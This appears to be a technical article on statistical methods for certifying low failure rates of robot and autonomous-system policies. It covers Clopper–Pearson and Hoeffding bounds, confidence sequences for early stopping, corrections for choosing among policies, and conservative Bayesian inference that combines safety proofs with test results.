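Hoeffding's bound is valid but loose. The inequality covers averages of any independent quantities with a known range, so it allows for the largest possible variance, which is 0.25 for a quantity between 0 and 1. A violation that occurs with probability 0.03 has a variance of only 0.029. Hoeffding's bound adds the same 12.2 percentage points however many violations are observed. This margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the Clopper–Pearson bound for a clean test shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. To show that $p$ is below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 clean rollouts with Clopper–Pearson and about 1.5 million with Hoeffding.

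*Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a paper on motion planning, proves that the Clopper–Pearson bound is never looser than Hoeffding's. Let $a$ be the gap between the Clopper–Pearson bound $u$ and the observed rate. If $p$ were equal to $u$, the probability of a count no higher than the one observed would be exactly $\alpha$, by construction. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this probability above by $e^{-2na^2}$, so $\alpha \le e^{-2na^2}$. Rearranging gives $a \le \sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$, which is Hoeffding's margin.

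The normal approximation can make a policy look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous error. It estimates the spread from the observed violation rate, so if a test has no violations, the estimated spread and the upper bound are both zero. This is the same error as calling the point in the square "100% safe" after 500 rollouts without a violation. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that for any fixed number of trials, the interval's chance of containing the true rate $p$ falls to zero as $p$ approaches zero.

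More data does not reliably fix the problem. Brown and colleagues take $p = 0.005$ and a nominal 95% two-sided interval. The share of intervals that contain 0.005 rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. At 592 trials, the interval for a single violation ends just below 0.005, so every campaign with one violation or none produces an interval that misses the true value. About a fifth of campaigns have that few violations.

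### What counts as a sound interval

Statistical model checking, a branch of software verification, estimates probabilities by running random simulations of a system's model. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a method sound if its intervals contain the true probability at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever the true probability is. Many popular intervals meet that level only on average over all values of $p$. The paper therefore classifies the Wilson, Agresti–Coull and several other intervals as unsound, along with the normal approximation.

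Brown and colleagues instead prefer short intervals whose coverage is close to the stated level on average, even if it dips below that level for some values of $p$. They therefore recommend the Wilson interval for small samples. That is reasonable for someone estimating many proportions of all sizes, but a safety test concerns one policy with a $p$ near zero, and good average coverage doesn't guarantee good coverage there. For 100 rollouts with no violations, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is 2.6%. If $p$ is really 2.7%, a test of 100 rollouts has no violations 6.5% of the time, so the bound is too low more often than the stated 5%.

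A continuity correction, a small adjustment for the fact that counts are whole numbers, does not fully fix the Wilson interval. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) lists the corrected interval as sound. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three, later reclassified it as unsound because its coverage falls short at high confidence levels when $p$ is near 0 or 1, the range where safety claims usually fall.

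Both papers find that Clopper–Pearson is sound and needs far fewer samples than Hoeffding. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes at most 9,701 samples with Clopper–Pearson, against 18,445 with Hoeffding. Meggendorfer and colleagues add that its usual nickname, the "exact" method, is slightly misleading because its actual coverage is often higher than the stated level. Counts are whole numbers, so no fixed rule based on the count alone can give exactly 95% coverage for every $p$.

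### Stopping early

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes that the tester chose $n$ without looking at the results. GS and colleagues list how many rollouts a buyer needs to certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence: 45 if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail. The list is correct for the use they intend, which is planning a test of fixed size.

A buyer might instead treat it as a schedule, accepting the policy after 45 clean rollouts and otherwise continuing to 77, then to 105 and 132. A policy whose true failure probability is just above 5% has a 9.9% chance of passing at the first look, within the allowance of 10%. The chance that it has passed rises to 14.5% by the second look, 17.6% by the third, and 19.9% by the fourth. The buyer's error rate is therefore about twice the stated one, although each of the four bounds would be valid in a test planned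 for that size.

A confidence interval can lose its guarantee entirely if there is no limit on how often it is checked. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that standard intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, can exclude the true value at some point with probability 1 if sampling continues forever. A procedure that stops when the interval looks good may stop at that point. The same paper reports that six earlier papers use standard intervals this way, which invalidates their correctness proofs. Budde and colleagues found the same mistake in software. Of ten tools that set the number of simulations automatically, only two used a sound method by default.

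Because every robot trial takes human effort, testers are strongly tempted to decide how many to run as the results come in. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, note that researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting, see the results one at a time, and may want to add a few more if the comparison is inconclusive. They describe this as p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Their test for comparing two policies lets the tester stop at any point up to a maximum fixed in advance. It divides the allowed error among the possible stopping points, and it needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

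A tester can stop at the first violation and reject the policy without raising the probability of a false safety claim, provided the plan allows one only after 100 clean rollouts. A false claim still requires 100 clean rollouts, and stopping early does not change the probability of that.

### Confidence sequences

A tester who wants to be able to stop at any time needs a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. A confidence sequence provides this with a series of intervals, one after each rollout. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating game-playing agents, gives the defining property that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every interval in the series contains the true value. The interval at which the tester stops therefore contains the true value with at least that probability, whatever the stopping rule.

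The simplest construction divides the allowed error among looks planned in advance. A tester who plans to look after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 rollouts can allow a 1% chance of error at each look, which keeps the total chance of error to at most 5%. The bound after 100 rollouts without a violation then rises from 3.0% to 4.5%, and the bound after 500 rises from 0.60% to 0.92%.

If the tester can keep looking indefinitely, the allowances must shrink over time, and Kueffner and colleagues show that how fast they shrink matters. Suppose the tester looks after every 100 rollouts and halves the allowance each time. The allowances still sum to 5%, but they shrink so fast that the bound could never fall below 0.69%, even in an endless run without violations. Allowances that shrink more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/k² at the kth look, avoid this floor.

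A better construction covers every rollout and uses Ville's inequality, which also underlies the proved bounds. Pick a candidate value $q$ for the failure probability. Before each rollout, predict the chance $v$ of a violation from the results so far. If a violation occurs, multiply a running score by $v/q$; otherwise multiply it by $(1-v)/(1-q)$. If $q$ is the true failure probability, the expected factor is

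$$q \cdot \frac{v}{q} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{1-v}{1-q} = 1,$$

so the score is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. At 95% confidence, the tester discards each $q$ whose score has reached 20, and the values that remain form the interval.

Kueffner and colleagues give a version in which the predictions come from a Beta distribution updated after each result. If that distribution starts out uniform, the score after $n$ clean rollouts is $1/((n+1)(1-q)^n)$, and the upper bound is

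$$u = 1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{n+1}\right)^{1/n}.$$

For 100 clean rollouts this is 7.3%, about two and a half times the fixed-sample bound. Much of the extra width comes from a poor first guess, because a uniform start predicts a violation in the first rollout with probability one half. The coverage guarantee holds for any predictions made before the result, so a tester who expects a safe policy can start from a lower guess. Starting from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 100, which predicts one violation in 101 rollouts, gives much tighter bounds:

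| Clean rollouts | Fixed test size | Any stopping time, uniform start | Any stopping time, start at 1 in 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 1.83% | 0.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.37% | 0.21% |

A wrong guess widens the interval but does not make it invalid. An interval that allows the test to stop at any time is wider than one for a fixed sample size, and the relative difference grows slowly as the test gets longer. For general intervals, Kueffner and colleagues report that the best achievable width shrinks like $\sqrt{\log\log n / n}$, compared with $\sqrt{1/n}$ for a fixed sample size.

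### Choosing among saved policies

Training a neural policy usually produces many saved versions, and engineers deploy the one that tests best. Suppose they test 20 versions 100 times each and choose one with no violations. The standard calculation gives a 95% upper bound of 2.95% on its violation rate, but it doesn't account for the engineers choosing that version by its test results. If all 20 versions have a true violation rate of 3%, each has a 4.8% chance of completing its 100 runs without a violation. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version does so is 62%, and the engineers would then report a bound of 2.95% for a policy whose true rate is 3%.

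The Bonferroni correction divides the error allowance by the number of versions. Each of the 20 bounds gets an allowance of $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. Whichever version the engineers choose, and for whatever reason, its bound is then covered. For a clean test of 100 rollouts the corrected bound is

$$1 - 0.0025^{1/100} \approx 5.8\%.$$

A policy that was not chosen from several tested versions would need only 50 clean rollouts for the same bound, because 0.0025 is the square of 0.05. Choosing among 20 versions therefore doubles the number of clean rollouts needed. The corrected bound rises slowly as the number of versions grows, reaching 9.4% at 1,000 versions. The number of versions has to include every version that the engineers would have chosen if its test had gone better, including those they discarded.

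The correction remains valid even if all versions face the same starting positions and disturbances, which makes their results dependent. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that each test can have a slightly larger allowance if the tests are independent, but here that lowers the bound only from 5.82% to 5.79%.

Testing the chosen version on fresh rollouts often takes fewer rollouts than a Bonferroni correction. After choosing a version, the engineers can run it another 100 times and compute the bound from those runs alone. If they see no violations, the bound is 3.0% without any correction, for a total of 2,100 rollouts. Getting the same bound through Bonferroni takes 200 clean rollouts for the chosen version, or 4,000 in total if every version gets the same test. But if the new test goes badly and the engineers switch to another version, they are selecting again and need to correct for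 it.

The theory in robotics papers often covers only candidates that were not chosen for their test results. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to certify plans from simulated rollouts, but its theorem applies to one fixed candidate, not to one that a user picks because its rollouts went well. *AnyRank* (2026) provides a method for ranking several robot policies that both controls errors across the comparisons and lets the tester stop early.

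### Small tests of cloned robot policies

Vincent and colleagues apply these ideas to behaviour cloning, which trains a robot policy to imitate human demonstrations. They bound the success rate from below, which also bounds the failure rate from above. On hardware, they tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts with another red object in view and in 38 of 50 with added objects of other colours. The 95% confidence lower bounds on the success rate are 3.5% and 64.1%, so a user who requires 60% success could accept the second setting but not the first.

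The observed rate in the second setting was 76%, so 50 rollouts leave a gap of about 12 percentage points between the rate and the bound. Even if a policy never violates a safety rule in 50 rollouts, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of a violation is still 5.8%. Showing that the risk is much smaller takes far more rollouts, or a technique such as importance sampling, which makes failures more common in simulation and reweights the results.

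Vincent and colleagues use a randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson bound to get tighter bounds from small samples. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before inverting the distribution. The result varies continuously instead of jumping between whole numbers, so the coverage is exactly 95%. No other bound with the same guarantee underestimates the success rate by less on average.

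The randomisation is awkward in a safety report because two testers with identical data will report different bounds. For 100 clean rollouts, the method gives an upper bound on $p$ anywhere from 0 to 2.95%, with a median of 2.3%, and the bound is exactly zero in one case out of 20. The long-run error rate is still 5%, but nobody should tell an operator that 100 rollouts have ruled out all risk. A tester could also redraw the random number until the bound looks good, which would be another form of selection. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound avoids these problems and is only modestly looser.

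Vincent and colleagues checked their method on five simulated tasks after changing the colours of objects or backgrounds. For each task they computed 100 bounds, each from 40 rollouts, and compared them with the success rate in 1,000 rollouts. Depending on the task, between 90% and 97% of the bounds held, and chance can explain that spread with only 100 bounds per task. The raw success rate from 40 rollouts was too high about half the time. The effects of the colour changes would have been hard to guess. Making a can green greatly lowered one policy's success rate, while making a cube blue had little effect on another's.

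The paper also compares two published policies, using a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1. Each bound has 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence (a Bonferroni correction). In all three settings, the lower bound for RT-2 was above the upper bound for VC-1.

### Acceptance tests over a grid of noise levels

GS and colleagues use much larger samples because their tests run entirely in simulation. They trained policies for three tasks: a four-legged "ant" with a speed limit, and a car and a simple point robot that must each reach a goal while avoiding hazards. For each task they used PPO, the related algorithm TRPO (trust region policy optimization), and a "Lagrangian" version of each that penalises safety costs during training. They added noise to the policy's observations, its actions or both. Each combination of noise strengths is one cell in a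 grid, usually of nine cells, and they ran 10,000 rollouts per cell. A policy passes in a cell if the Clopper–Pearson bound on its combined rate of task failures and safety violations is at most 5%.

Without noise, only two of the 12 policies passed, both trained with the Lagrangian version of TRPO. The same algorithm narrowly missed on the car task. The bounds for the other nine policies ranged from 8% to almost 100%. These are the results for Lagrangian TRPO, including a test with adversarial noise, whose size GS and colleagues capped at each step:

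| Task | Failure rate without noise | Bound without noise | Cells passed under adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81% | 1.04% | 7 of 9 |
| Car | 4.60% | 5.10% | 2 of 9 |
| Point robot | 2.87% | 3.28% | 9 of 9 |

The ant policy had no safety violations in its 10,000 noise-free rollouts, which gives a bound of about 0.04% on the rate of violations alone. Random noise in the observations caused far more failures than noise in the actions. With Gaussian observation noise at the 5% setting, the car policy failed in 74% of rollouts and the point-robot policy in 39%.

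GS and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction over the 9 or 12 grid cells of each policy and noise type, so all the bounds in one grid hold simultaneously with 90% confidence. The noise-free car policy fails because of this correction; its uncorrected 90% bound would be about 4.9%, a pass. They describe no correction across policies or noise types, but a buyer choosing the best of the four policies from all the results would need one. Four policies, three noise types and nine cells per grid give 108 bounds per task. Correcting for all of them would raise the point robot's noise-free bound only from 3.3% to about 3.4%, but it would turn all four of the car policy's passes under Gaussian and adversarial noise into fails.

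The car results also show that a verdict near the threshold means little. The policy fails without noise but passes in both cells with Gaussian noise in its actions, where its observed failure rate was 4.4%. The difference between the noisy and noiseless rates is within sampling error, so noise probably did not improve the driving. The observed rate was below 5% in all nine adversarial cells, yet seven of them failed. A fail means that 10,000 rollouts did not establish, at the required confidence, that the true rate is below the limit, though it may still be.

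For average rewards, GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which again gives a loose bound. The PPO policy for the point robot earned an average reward of about 26 under mild action noise, but the guaranteed minimum was −274. A margin of 300 after 10,000 rollouts implies an assumed reward range of about 20,000.

The definition of a violation matters more than any of these statistical choices. Each task adds up a safety cost during the rollout, and the main results count a violation only when the total exceeds a budget of 100. The Lagrangian policies had trained with a cost limit of 25. GS and colleagues report that, for the ant policy under adversarial noise, the average bound over the nine cells rises from 3.2% with a budget of 100 to 38% with a budget of 50 and 80% with a budget of 25.

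## Bayesian bounds and how a proof can enter the prior

A Clopper–Pearson bound depends only on the counts, so two policies with the same counts get the same bound even if only one has a safety proof. Bayesian inference can also take the proof into account, because a proof is a reason to choose a prior that puts more probability on small values of $p$.

### Updating a Beta prior

The usual prior for an unknown probability is a Beta distribution, with a density proportional to $p^{c-1}(1-p)^{d-1}$. The constants $c$ and $d$ set its shape, and when both equal 1 it is the uniform prior. The chance of $k$ violations in $n$ independent rollouts is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, so the posterior density is proportional to

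$$p^{c+k-1}(1-p)^{d+n-k-1}.$$

This is another Beta distribution, with parameters $c+k$ and $d+n-k$. The prior therefore works like extra data, with $c$ added to the violations and $d$ to the clean rollouts. The posterior mean, $(c+k)/(c+d+n)$, is the analyst's probability of a violation in the next rollout. After 500 rollouts without a violation, three priors give:

| Prior | $c$ | $d$ | 95% upper bound |
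|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 0.596% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.383% |
| Density proportional to $1/(1-p)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.597% |

The Jeffreys prior favours values near 0 and 1, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that regulatory guidance suggests it. The third prior reproduces the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for any count, because that bound is a quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. This prior is improper, meaning that the area under its density is infinite, and the infinite part lies close to $p = 1$. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is therefore the same as the bound a Bayesian would get after starting with the expectation that the policy fails almost every time.

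The choice of prior matters most when violations are rare, because $c$ is then large compared with $k$. With 50 violations in 500 rollouts, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give bounds of 12.5% and 12.4%. With no violations, the uniform bound is 1.56 times the Jeffreys bound, however many rollouts there are. A prior with $c = 0.1$ would give a bound of 0.12% after 500 clean rollouts, a fifth of the uniform figure.

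### A proof as part of the prior

An engineer with a proved bound of one in a million could choose a Beta prior concentrated near zero, but the theorem doesn't justify one. It limits $p$ only if the model holds. The assessor has to supply the missing number, a probability $q$ that the proof's assumptions hold in use. If $b$ is the proved bound and $r$ is an upper limit on the chance of a violation when the assumptions fail, then

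$$\Pr[\text{violation in the next rollout}] \le q\,b + (1-q)\,r.$$

The left side is the assessor's overall probability, which averages over their uncertainty about $p$. With $b = 10^{-6}$, $q = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, the right side is 0.1000009, or about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the assumptions. Proving a tighter bound, $b = 10^{-9}$, would still give about 10%, and a much looser one, $b = 10^{-3}$, would give about 10.1%.

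Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The reader's probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Although a flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, practically any other value is higher.

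This kind of doubt was central to the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. Its software protection system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, and the regulators eventually accepted a figure of one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that reasonable confidence in the stronger claim made the weaker one safe to treat as true. By the formula with $r = 1$, an assessor has to be 99.91% sure of one in 10,000 to treat one in 1,000 as the failure probability.

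### Adding 500 clean rollouts

The 10% falls quickly once the policy has run without a violation, but how far depends on what the assessor believes about $p$ when the assumptions fail. A uniform prior for that case, which looks neutral, gives a posterior mean of $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ after 500 clean rollouts, almost as low as the proved bound.

This result is far too optimistic. Under the uniform prior, a policy whose proof has failed would pass all 500 rollouts only once in 501 times, so a clean test counts as near-conclusive evidence that the assumptions hold. But if the noise model is slightly wrong, $p$ might be 0.002, and the policy would then pass all 500 rollouts 37% of the time. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that people who must supply a complete prior add assumptions they cannot justify, and that with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions.

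Suppose instead that the assessor commits to one statement only, that $p \le 10^{-6}$ with probability 0.9. Infinitely many priors agree with it, and the cautious choice is the one with the highest posterior mean. Its 0.9 sits at the top of the permitted range, at $10^{-6}$. The other 0.1 is harder to place. At $p = 1$ it does the most harm before the test, but one clean rollout rules it out and the mean drops to $10^{-6}$. Just above $10^{-6}$ it survives the test but adds hardly any risk. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst arrangement puts it all at a single point $z$ in between, where it maximises

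$$\frac{0.9\,b\,(1-b)^n + 0.1\,z\,(1-z)^n}{0.9\,(1-b)^n + 0.1\,(1-z)^n}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(n+1)z = 1 + nb + \frac{0.1\,(1-z)^{n+1}}{0.9\,(1-b)^n}.$$

For $n = 500$ and $b = 10^{-6}$ the solution is $z = 0.00208$. A policy that fails once in about 480 rollouts passes the test 35% of the time, so a pass reduces the weight on $z$ from 10% to 3.8%. Multiplying 0.038 by 0.00208 gives $7.9 \times 10^{-5}$, and the proved bound adds about $10^{-6}$, so the worst-case posterior mean is about $8 \times 10^{-5}$. Without the proof, the uniform prior gives a mean of 1/502, or about $2 \times 10^{-3}$. The proof reduces the risk estimate by a factor of 25, even though the assessor gave it a one-in-ten chance of being irrelevant and assumed the worst in that case.

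The same assessor might want to know how confident they can be that $p \le 10^{-5}$. The least favourable prior for this question puts the 0.1 just above $10^{-5}$, and the posterior confidence is

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-6})^{500}}{0.9\,(1-10^{-6})^{500} + 0.1\,(1-10^{-5})^{500}} = 0.9004.$$

Before the test, the confidence that $p$ was below the limit was 0.9000. A policy with $p = 10^{-5}$ passes 500 rollouts 99.5% of the time and one with $p = 10^{-6}$ passes 99.95% of the time, so a test without violations barely distinguishes them. The test changes the mean of $p$ more, because the mean weights each possible value by its size and 500 rollouts are enough to rule out most of the large values. Confidence depends only on whether $p$ is above the limit, so a value slightly above it counts as much as a value of 1.

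| Clean rollouts | Mean from tests alone, uniform prior | Worst-case mean with the proof | Worst-case confidence that $p \le 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.900 |
| 50 | 0.019 | $7.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.900 |
| 500 | 0.0020 | $8.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.9004 |
| 5,000 | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $8.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.904 |
| 50,000 | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.934 |

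Raising the confidence to 95% takes about 83,000 clean rollouts. A short test raises confidence in a weaker claim much more. After the same 500 rollouts, the worst-case confidence is 93.7% that $p$ is below 0.001 and 99.9% that it is below 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues caution against reusing the worst-case prior for one question to answer another, because doing so always makes the policy look safer. In this example, the prior worst for the mean would give 96.2% confidence that $p \le 10^{-5}$, but the true worst case is 90.04%. The prior worst for confidence would give a mean of $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, which is about forty times too low.

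### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations above use conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and others developed for safety-critical software such as nuclear protection systems. The assessor states only the probabilities that the evidence supports, chooses a quantity of interest, and finds its least favourable value over every prior consistent with those probabilities. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the guarantee that no other prior consistent with the stated probabilities can lead to a lower posterior confidence.

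Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for three numbers. The first is an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, the failure rate that the developers aimed for. The second is the probability $\theta$ that they achieved it. The third is a lower limit $p_l$ on the failure rate, which is above zero because even flawless software runs on hardware that can break. For a policy with a proof, $\varepsilon$ is the proved bound $b$ and $\theta$ is $q$.

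They want the lowest posterior confidence that $p$ is at most some claimed limit $t$, where $t$ is above $\varepsilon$. Their proof begins with any prior that fits the stated beliefs and makes it worse in steps:

1. Divide the possible values of $p$ into those up to $\varepsilon$, those between $\varepsilon$ and $t$, and those above $t$. By the mean value theorem, a single point in each range can replace all the probability there without changing the posterior confidence.
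2. Move the probability in the middle range to the point above $t$. This always lowers the confidence, so the worst prior has nothing in the middle.
3. Slide the lower point to where the observed data are least likely, and the upper point to where they are most likely.

Writing $L(x) = x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$ for the likelihood and $x_1$ and $x_3$ for the final positions of the two points, the worst-case confidence is

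$$\frac{\theta\,L(x_1)}{\theta\,L(x_1) + (1-\theta)\,L(x_3)}.$$

When there are no failures, $x_1 = \varepsilon$ and $x_3 = t$. Solving for the amount of clean operation needed to reach confidence $C$ gives, for small rates,

$$n \approx \frac{1}{t-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right).$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial and a fatality as a failure. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per hundred million miles, and the developers' goal is a rate a hundred times lower. To show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, a classical calculation from tests alone requires 275 million fatality-free miles. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car met its goal would need 69 million, while one who was 10% sure would need 476 million. By the formula above, the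 Bayesian and classical requirements are equal when the prior confidence is just under one half. Evidence from before the road test therefore reduces the required mileage only if it makes the car at least about as likely to meet its goal as to miss it.

The method cannot support a claim below $\varepsilon$, however long the car drives without a fatality. The assessor has not said how the probability below $\varepsilon$ is spread, so the worst case puts it all at $\varepsilon$.

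A fleet operator may care more about the chance of getting through the next year without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, find the prior that makes this chance lowest when the assessor gives probability $q$ to the software having no dangerous faults, so that $b = 0$. After a year of clean operation, the chance of another clean year at the same fleet size is at least 97% with $q = 0.9$ and at least 83% with $q = 0.5$. Over a longer future the guarantee declines towards $q$ but never falls below it. A proof with $b$ above zero gives a weaker guarantee of $q(1-b)^m$ over $m$ rollouts. With $q = 0.9$ and $b = 10^{-6}$, this is about 0.33 over a million rollouts.

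Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that this is how the certification of airliner software actually works. A new type makes perhaps a thousand test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million flights, so no test programme could cover a type's lifetime. Regulators need only enough confidence for a small fleet's first six months of operation. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next six.

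Assessors can also state more than one probability. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the survival problem for any number of intervals, with a stated probability for each. As the intervals get finer, the worst case converges to the ordinary Bayesian answer for a full prior. With few intervals, the two can differ greatly. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. If the assessor keeps only what the uniform prior implies about three intervals, divided at $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, the same claim requires 46,861 demands without a failure. The difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within the intervals, and few assessors could defend that spread.

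All these results assume independent rollouts. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the conservative results significantly.

### After a violation

A single violation can remove the benefit of the proof. Suppose one of the 500 rollouts contains a violation, and the assessor has stated only that $p \le 10^{-6}$ with probability 0.9. A prior that puts this 0.9 at exactly $p = 0$ is consistent with the statement, and under that prior the violation could not have happened if the proof's assumptions held. All the posterior probability then moves to the other 0.1, where the statement sets no upper limit on $p$, so the worst-case posterior mean is 1, and further rollouts without violations would not lower it.

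Salako and Muhammad argue that this caution shows the stated beliefs were too weak to rule out an unfavourable conclusion. They reject the complaint that it is excessive and say the assessor has to state more beliefs. In their survival problem, an assessor needs at least three intervals to recover from a failure, with evidence that the failure rate is very low but not zero.

The floor $p_l$ in the self-driving example serves this purpose. Zhao and colleagues find that, with one fatality, 90% prior confidence in the goal and a floor of $10^{-15}$ per mile, it takes 3.88 billion miles to show a rate below $4.12 \times 10^{-9}$, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The required distance depends on the floor, which has little to do with ordinary driving risk. Raising the floor to $10^{-12}$ would reduce the distance to about 2.2 billion miles.

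Developers often respond to a violation by retraining the policy and starting a new count. Salako and Muhammad recommend a stricter rule, due to Bev Littlewood and David Wright, under which developers keep the old record and assume that the fix changed nothing. One failure then raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229 under the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 under the three-interval version.

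The test log also has to distinguish kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can brake when it should not or fail to brake when it should. The assessor believes that the combined error rate cannot be below some tiny floor. After one failure of unrecorded type, enough failure-free operation restores the assessor's lost confidence, but no amount restores it if the log shows that the failure was a false alarm. This is because the assessor's belief allows a good monitor to have a false-alarm rate of zero and make all its errors by missing hazards. An assessor who merges the two types of failure to be cautious therefore ends up overconfident. Evidence for a separate floor on each type of error corrects this.

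### Carrying evidence to a new operating domain

A clean record in one city is some evidence about another, but it isn't obvious how much. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to two failure rates, one for a city A where the car has driven without a fatality and one for a new city B. The assessor keeps the 90% confidence that the car met its goal in A and adds a probability $\varphi$ that B is no more dangerous. The claim for B is again parity with human drivers at 95% confidence, after 69 million clean miles in A:

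| Confidence that B is no worse | Further clean miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

When the assessor is 80% confident in the comparison with A, the car needs more miles in B than the 69 million that sufficed in A starting from zero, because the assessor has expressed confidence only in that comparison and not directly in the goal for B. A very long clean record in A can even make matters worse. The least favourable prior puts the 20% doubt on a combination in which the car is almost perfectly safe in A and slightly too dangerous in B, and every further clean mile in A makes that combination more likely.

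Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, add the missing belief. Their example is a vehicle that has driven in a city during the winter and will drive there in the summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer. The assessor is 80% confident for each season that the failure probability per scenario is at most 0.0001, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios alone, they report a worst-case confidence of 0.844 that the summer failure probability is at most 0.001. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 0.899, and they estimate that these can replace about 120 summer scenarios.

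The two confidence figures appear too high to be worst cases. This prior satisfies all the stated beliefs:

| Probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |

It gives a confidence of 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it. By this calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 160 summer ones would, so the ratio that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report is about right, though their confidence levels are not. With either set of figures, the winter record modestly reduces the summer testing needed, and each additional winter scenario reduces it by less. This is because no amount of winter driving is evidence against the case in the third row of the table, where winter is safe and summer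 is not.

### Where q comes from

Critics can fairly object that $q$ is the only part of the combined calculation that doesn't come from a theorem or a count. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, describe the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic and expect many assessments to stay qualitative, with confidence expressed as "adequate". Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software assessor sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Salako and Muhammad accept that the evidence need not determine a single correct value.

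An engineer who leaves out $q$ and presents $b$ as the risk has in effect set $q$ to 1. Even crude base rates suggest that this is too high. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of the biomedical literature, which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Computer-checked proofs avoid most calculation errors, but they cannot show that the model fits the machine.

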